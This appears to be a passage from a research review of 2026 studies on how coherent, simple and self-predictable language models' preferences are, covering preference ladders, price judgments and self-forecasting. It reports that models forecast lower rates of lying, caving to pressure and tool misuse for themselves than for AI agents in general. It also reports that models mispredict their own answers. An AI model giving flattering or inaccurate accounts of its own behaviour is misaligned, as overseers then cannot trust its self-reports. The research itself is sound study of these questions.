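These models have preferences in the economists' sense, but a ranking that predicts an agent's answers to "A or B?" may describe only that part of its policy. Zhou and Ackerman mention an experiment by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

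### A hundred ladders

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' choices stay consistent as an outcome gradually gets better. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, ordered from worst to best, with the original in the middle. A ladder about a flat might run from constant traffic noise to complete silence. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people revised them, and another model checked that each version was better than the one before. A hundred ladders passed the checks.

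Each model compared every rung of every ladder with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. This gives 3,000 curves, each showing how often each of the seven rungs of one ladder beat one statement. A curve passes if the win rate never falls from one rung to the next. The table shows the percentage of curves that passed for six models, with and without reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before answering.

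| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning raised the score of every model in the table except GLM-4.5-Hybrid. Scores didn't consistently rise or fall with size, since GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than both the smaller Nano and the full-sized GPT-5.4. Three sizes from one family are weak evidence about size in general. Ajayi and colleagues also point out that developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which may make the small ones more consistent.

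When models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the higher one about 97 percent of the time. This can produce a circle in which a model chooses, for example, rung 5 over rung 4, rung 4 over some statement, and that statement over rung 5. A curve can also fail without containing a circle, because a fall from 50 to 48 percent is enough to fail but may not reverse any preference.

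### Why a model can pass one test and fail the other

The fitting procedure gives each outcome a separate number, so it can fit any consistent table, whether or not a short rule generates that table. It would perfectly fit the choices of the agent with a shuffled ranking of flats. We could fit the agent's 27 numbers to some of its choices and use them to predict the rest, because both flats in every new pair would already have numbers. The procedure doesn't require a quieter flat to have a higher number than a noisier one.

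The ladder test does require something like this. Suppose an agent ranked all the rungs and statements in random order and always followed that ranking. A curve would pass only if the rungs that beat the statement were the top ones on the ladder. On average, about 30 percent of curves would pass, even though the agent's preferences would be perfectly coherent.

Failing the ladder test therefore isn't enough to show that an agent is incoherent. The evidence that the language models are incoherent is stronger because they also compared the rungs directly. The agent with the shuffled ranking would choose the higher rung only about half the time, which would be consistent with its ranking. The language models nearly always chose the higher rung, but often didn't follow the same order when they compared the rungs with something else.

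The two sets of scores differ partly because the ladder test is strict. Each curve has six steps, and a fall at any step fails the whole curve. If each step had a 94.4 percent chance of going the right way, independently of the others, only 71 percent of curves would pass. In a version of GLM-4.5 that had only been through the first stage of training, 87 percent of curves had a reliable upward trend, but only 10 percent passed.

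The test can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but only 58 percent of its curves had a reliable upward trend, the smallest share of any model tested. A flat curve can be coherent, since all seven versions of an outcome may be better than the statement, but it doesn't show that the model can put those versions in order. Reasoning also made reliable upward trends less common in all three GPT-5.4 models, so some of their improvement may come from flatter curves.

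Random slips don't seem to explain all the failures. Ajayi and colleagues found that models usually made the same choice almost every time they saw a given pair. Failures were also much more common on some subjects than others. When the models used reasoning, an average of 89 percent of curves about life and species passed, compared with 39 percent of those about personal freedom.

### Asking for prices

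Models can rank options consistently and still be inconsistent about how much better one is than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of what a person wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They asked the models for the most this person would pay for each item, and what change in one offer's price would make the person indifferent between it and another.

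A model's answers about the most a person would pay for each of two apartments should agree with its answer about how much the rent on the preferred one could rise before the person stopped preferring it. If the person would pay up to $2,300 a month for one and up to $2,000 for the other, and both cost $1,900, the rent on the first could rise by $300. If the model's answer is $150, no set of dollar values fits all three answers.

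Ford and colleagues asked 300 questions 15 times each to separate lasting disagreements from random variation. They divided the questions into nine groups, each covering one kind of item and one description of a person. For five of the six models, no set of dollar values fitted the average answers in any group. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, no set fitted in four of the nine groups. The best-fitting values were typically off by 2 to 6 percent of the price for apartments and 19 to 45 percent for hotel rooms. The two ways of asking reliably favoured different offers in 2 to 12 percent of comparisons, depending on the model.

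These models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the results don't show that the models' own preferences are incoherent. People also state inconsistent prices, and Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions. But an agent that uses such estimates to buy things for its owner could make different choices depending on how it framed the question.

Models seem to do better when they only have to choose. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' choices across separate menus of economic options rarely formed cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

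### Variation between runs

A model may answer differently each time it tries the same task. Hägele and colleagues measured what share of a model's error comes from this variation. They found that the share was larger on questions where models reasoned for longer. Those questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared answers to the same question. The answers with longer reasoning varied more but were about as accurate as those with shorter reasoning.

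Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors overall. Variation made up a smaller share of their errors on easy questions. But on the hardest questions, its share stayed the same or grew with model size, though this trend was noisy.

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got bigger, their consistent errors shrank faster than their variation. The researchers suggest that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

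Some researchers expect that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, its failures will usually be inconsistent and won't fit the pursuit of any stable goal. But variation between runs is better evidence of how well an agent pursues its goal than of whether it has one. A chess player that only ever wants to win can lose each game through a different blunder. Most of its errors would then come from variation, even though its goal is coherent and simple to state.

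Randomness also limits self-prediction, just as tossing a coin does in matching pennies. Averaging several answers makes the result steadier, as Hägele and colleagues showed with groups of up to 32, but an agent can't average actions that it can take only once.

### Models forecasting themselves

Models can be wrong about their own behaviour even on very simple questions. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a school maths problem with the answer 623, and both solved it. When the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine runs out of ten and Gemini did so in all ten. Yet when they showed each model both versions and asked whether the change would affect its answer, both said no.

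This is one of nine kinds of question in their test, which works much like the Sunday test for the flat-hunter. They compare each model's forecasts with those of a simple rule based only on how often the model does something overall. If a model changes its answer in 5 percent of cases, for example, the rule "it never changes" is right 95 percent of the time, so a model that does no better gets no credit. Models showed some skill but scored far below perfect, and the most capable models weren't always the best at it. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92 percent chance that its code for one problem would use at least one of a list of built-in functions, but it did so in only one of five attempts.

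Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested broader tendencies, such as giving in to pressure, lying and misusing tools. They used nine sets of tests and 12 model entries, counting three models twice, with and without reasoning. For example, they measured how often a model gives up a correct answer in each academic subject when the user objects, then asked the model to forecast these rates. Llama-3.3-70B forecast 0 percent for every subject, although its actual rates varied.

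They scored forecasts by their correlation with behaviour, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. They also asked models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and checked how well each model's behaviour matched other models' forecasts about themselves.

| What the forecaster sees | Model's forecast about itself | Its forecast about AI agents in general | Other models' forecasts about themselves |
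|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking a model about itself still worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general (the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is not statistically significant). The average of other models' actual behaviour was a better predictor than any of these forecasts, with a correlation of 0.53. A model shown its own past behaviour reached 0.19, while a different model shown the same record reached 0.28.

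A model that behaves like a typical AI agent could forecast its own behavior well from general information about how AI agents behave. But these models' forecasts about themselves were poor, and the comparisons suggest that their self-models contain little about how they differ from other models.

When agents had to follow a policy through a long interaction, up to about 97 percent of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model, so there was a lot for a model to know about itself. In the two tests of this kind, forecasts from the exact questions reached correlations of only 0.11 and 0.22. However, the models had to predict the whole interaction after seeing only how it began.

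Asking models about themselves also made their forecasts more flattering. When they saw only a description, they forecast rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The most capable models did no better than smaller ones in a comparison on four sets of tests, though Blandfort and Pawar can't rule out a small improvement.

### Training a model to know itself

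In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own responses and compared them with other models trained to predict the same responses. If a model predicted its own responses better than the other models did, they took this as evidence that it has access to facts about itself that an outsider lacks.

Later experiments give less support to that interpretation. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to train three models to answer questions about their own behaviour. All three improved, and some of the improvement carried over to kinds of question they hadn't trained on. But a trained Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behaviour better than the trained Llama model could. When Qwen was paired with GPT-OSS, each model had an advantage in predicting itself on one task. General ability seems to matter at least as much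 for predicting a model's behaviour as being that model.

Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at forecasting the behaviour they had trained on, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their forecasts partly matched how they had acted before it. The improvement didn't carry over broadly to other behaviours. More training on up-to-date records might help, but it could change the behaviour again.

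This may matter less when training changes a model only slightly. Zeng and colleagues used records from before training for most of their tasks. When they updated the records during training instead, the results didn't differ significantly.

### Looking for a short rule

Short formulas describe some of the preferences researchers have measured. Mazeika and colleagues found that a model's utility for N units of a good often fits a ln(N) + b, where ln is the natural logarithm and a and b are fitted numbers. Going from 10 to 100 units then adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. Two numbers therefore cover every quantity of one good, but each good has its own pair, and the formula doesn't explain how one good's numbers relate to another's. In GPT-4o, for example, the fitted curves imply that about ten American lives are worth one Japanese life.

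Other researchers start with a formula for a model's preferences and estimate its parameters. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* estimates attitudes to risk, which differ nearly fourfold between model families. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a single utility function, which includes social and environmental preferences, for both strategic games and ten types of choice task. It estimates the preferences together with parameters for how the model makes decisions, much as Armstrong and Mindermann separate a goal from a planner. Such a formula can briefly describe preferences about money or fairness, but it leaves out most of what a model might care about.

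In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for simple rules in choices where no answer is better than another. They asked models which of two numbers, baby names or fictional cities they preferred, and tested 29 features that might explain the choices. The five models they report on chose the larger number 70 to 79 percent of the time. "Take the larger number" is a very short rule, and it predicts these choices much better than chance.

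However, it still misses more than a fifth of them, and some of the other influences have little to do with the options. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever name came first 82 percent of the time. The researchers also asked each question in 50 wordings and found that small changes altered which features mattered. A full description of the models' choices would have to include those effects.

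In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted utilities to two models' choices between tasks, then searched each model's internal activity for a direction that tracked those utilities. A direction here is a fixed set of weights, one for each number in the activity, that combine the numbers into a single score. On tasks they hadn't used in the search, the scores correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B.

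Researchers could also change Gemma's choices by adding to the activity along this direction for one task and subtracting from it for the other. Gemma chose a given task about 1 percent or 99 percent of the time, depending on whether they added or subtracted for that task.

This suggests that the model represents how much it favours a task in a fairly simple way, but it doesn't show that its preferences are simple. A dial attached to the agent with the shuffled ranking could show the utility of whichever flat the agent was looking at. The dial would show only one number at a time, and its readings would predict every choice, but describing the ranking would still take 93 bits. In Gemma, a large network computes the activity that the score comes from, and the rule the network follows could be very long.

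The model's preferences also depend on the character it is playing. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character, its utilities had a slightly negative correlation with the ordinary assistant's. The same direction still predicted the evil character's preferences somewhat, with a correlation of 0.24. Anyone describing the model's preferences would therefore have to cover its characters too, or specify which one they mean.

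Reducing preferences to a few dimensions can also be misleading. Mazeika and colleagues compared models with simulated politicians on 150 policies and found that their preferences differed mainly along a left-right political axis. Because this comparison measures differences, it doesn't show how complicated their shared preferences are.

None of these studies tests whether a short rule can reproduce a model's utilities across a wide range of outcomes. Such a test could start from Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes. An arbitrary ranking of them takes about 3,770 bits to specify. Researchers could look for the shortest rule, in ordinary English or a fixed programming language, that predicted most of a model's choices, including choices about outcomes not used to find the rule. A rule of a few hundred bits that did this would be good evidence of a fairly simple goal, but failing to find one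 would not show that none exists.

### All three properties in one system

None of these studies measures coherence, simplicity and self-predictability in the same system. GPT-5.5 comes closest to having results for two of them, coherence and self-predictability. Ford and colleagues found that its price estimates didn't fit a single set of dollar values, and Zeng and colleagues found that it wrongly predicted its own answer to a maths problem. But the first test was about a stranger's taste in apartments, flights and hotels, and the second was about arithmetic, so we can learn little from the results about how the two properties are related.

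A better test would measure all three properties on the same set of choices. Researchers could ask a model to predict which outcome it would choose from each of several pairs, then offer it the same pairs in separate conversations. They could measure coherence by counting cycles in its choices (such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A), simplicity by finding how short a rule could predict the choices, and self-predictability by comparing the choices with the model's forecasts. Repeating this with many models would show whether those with simpler or more coherent preferences also predict themselves better.
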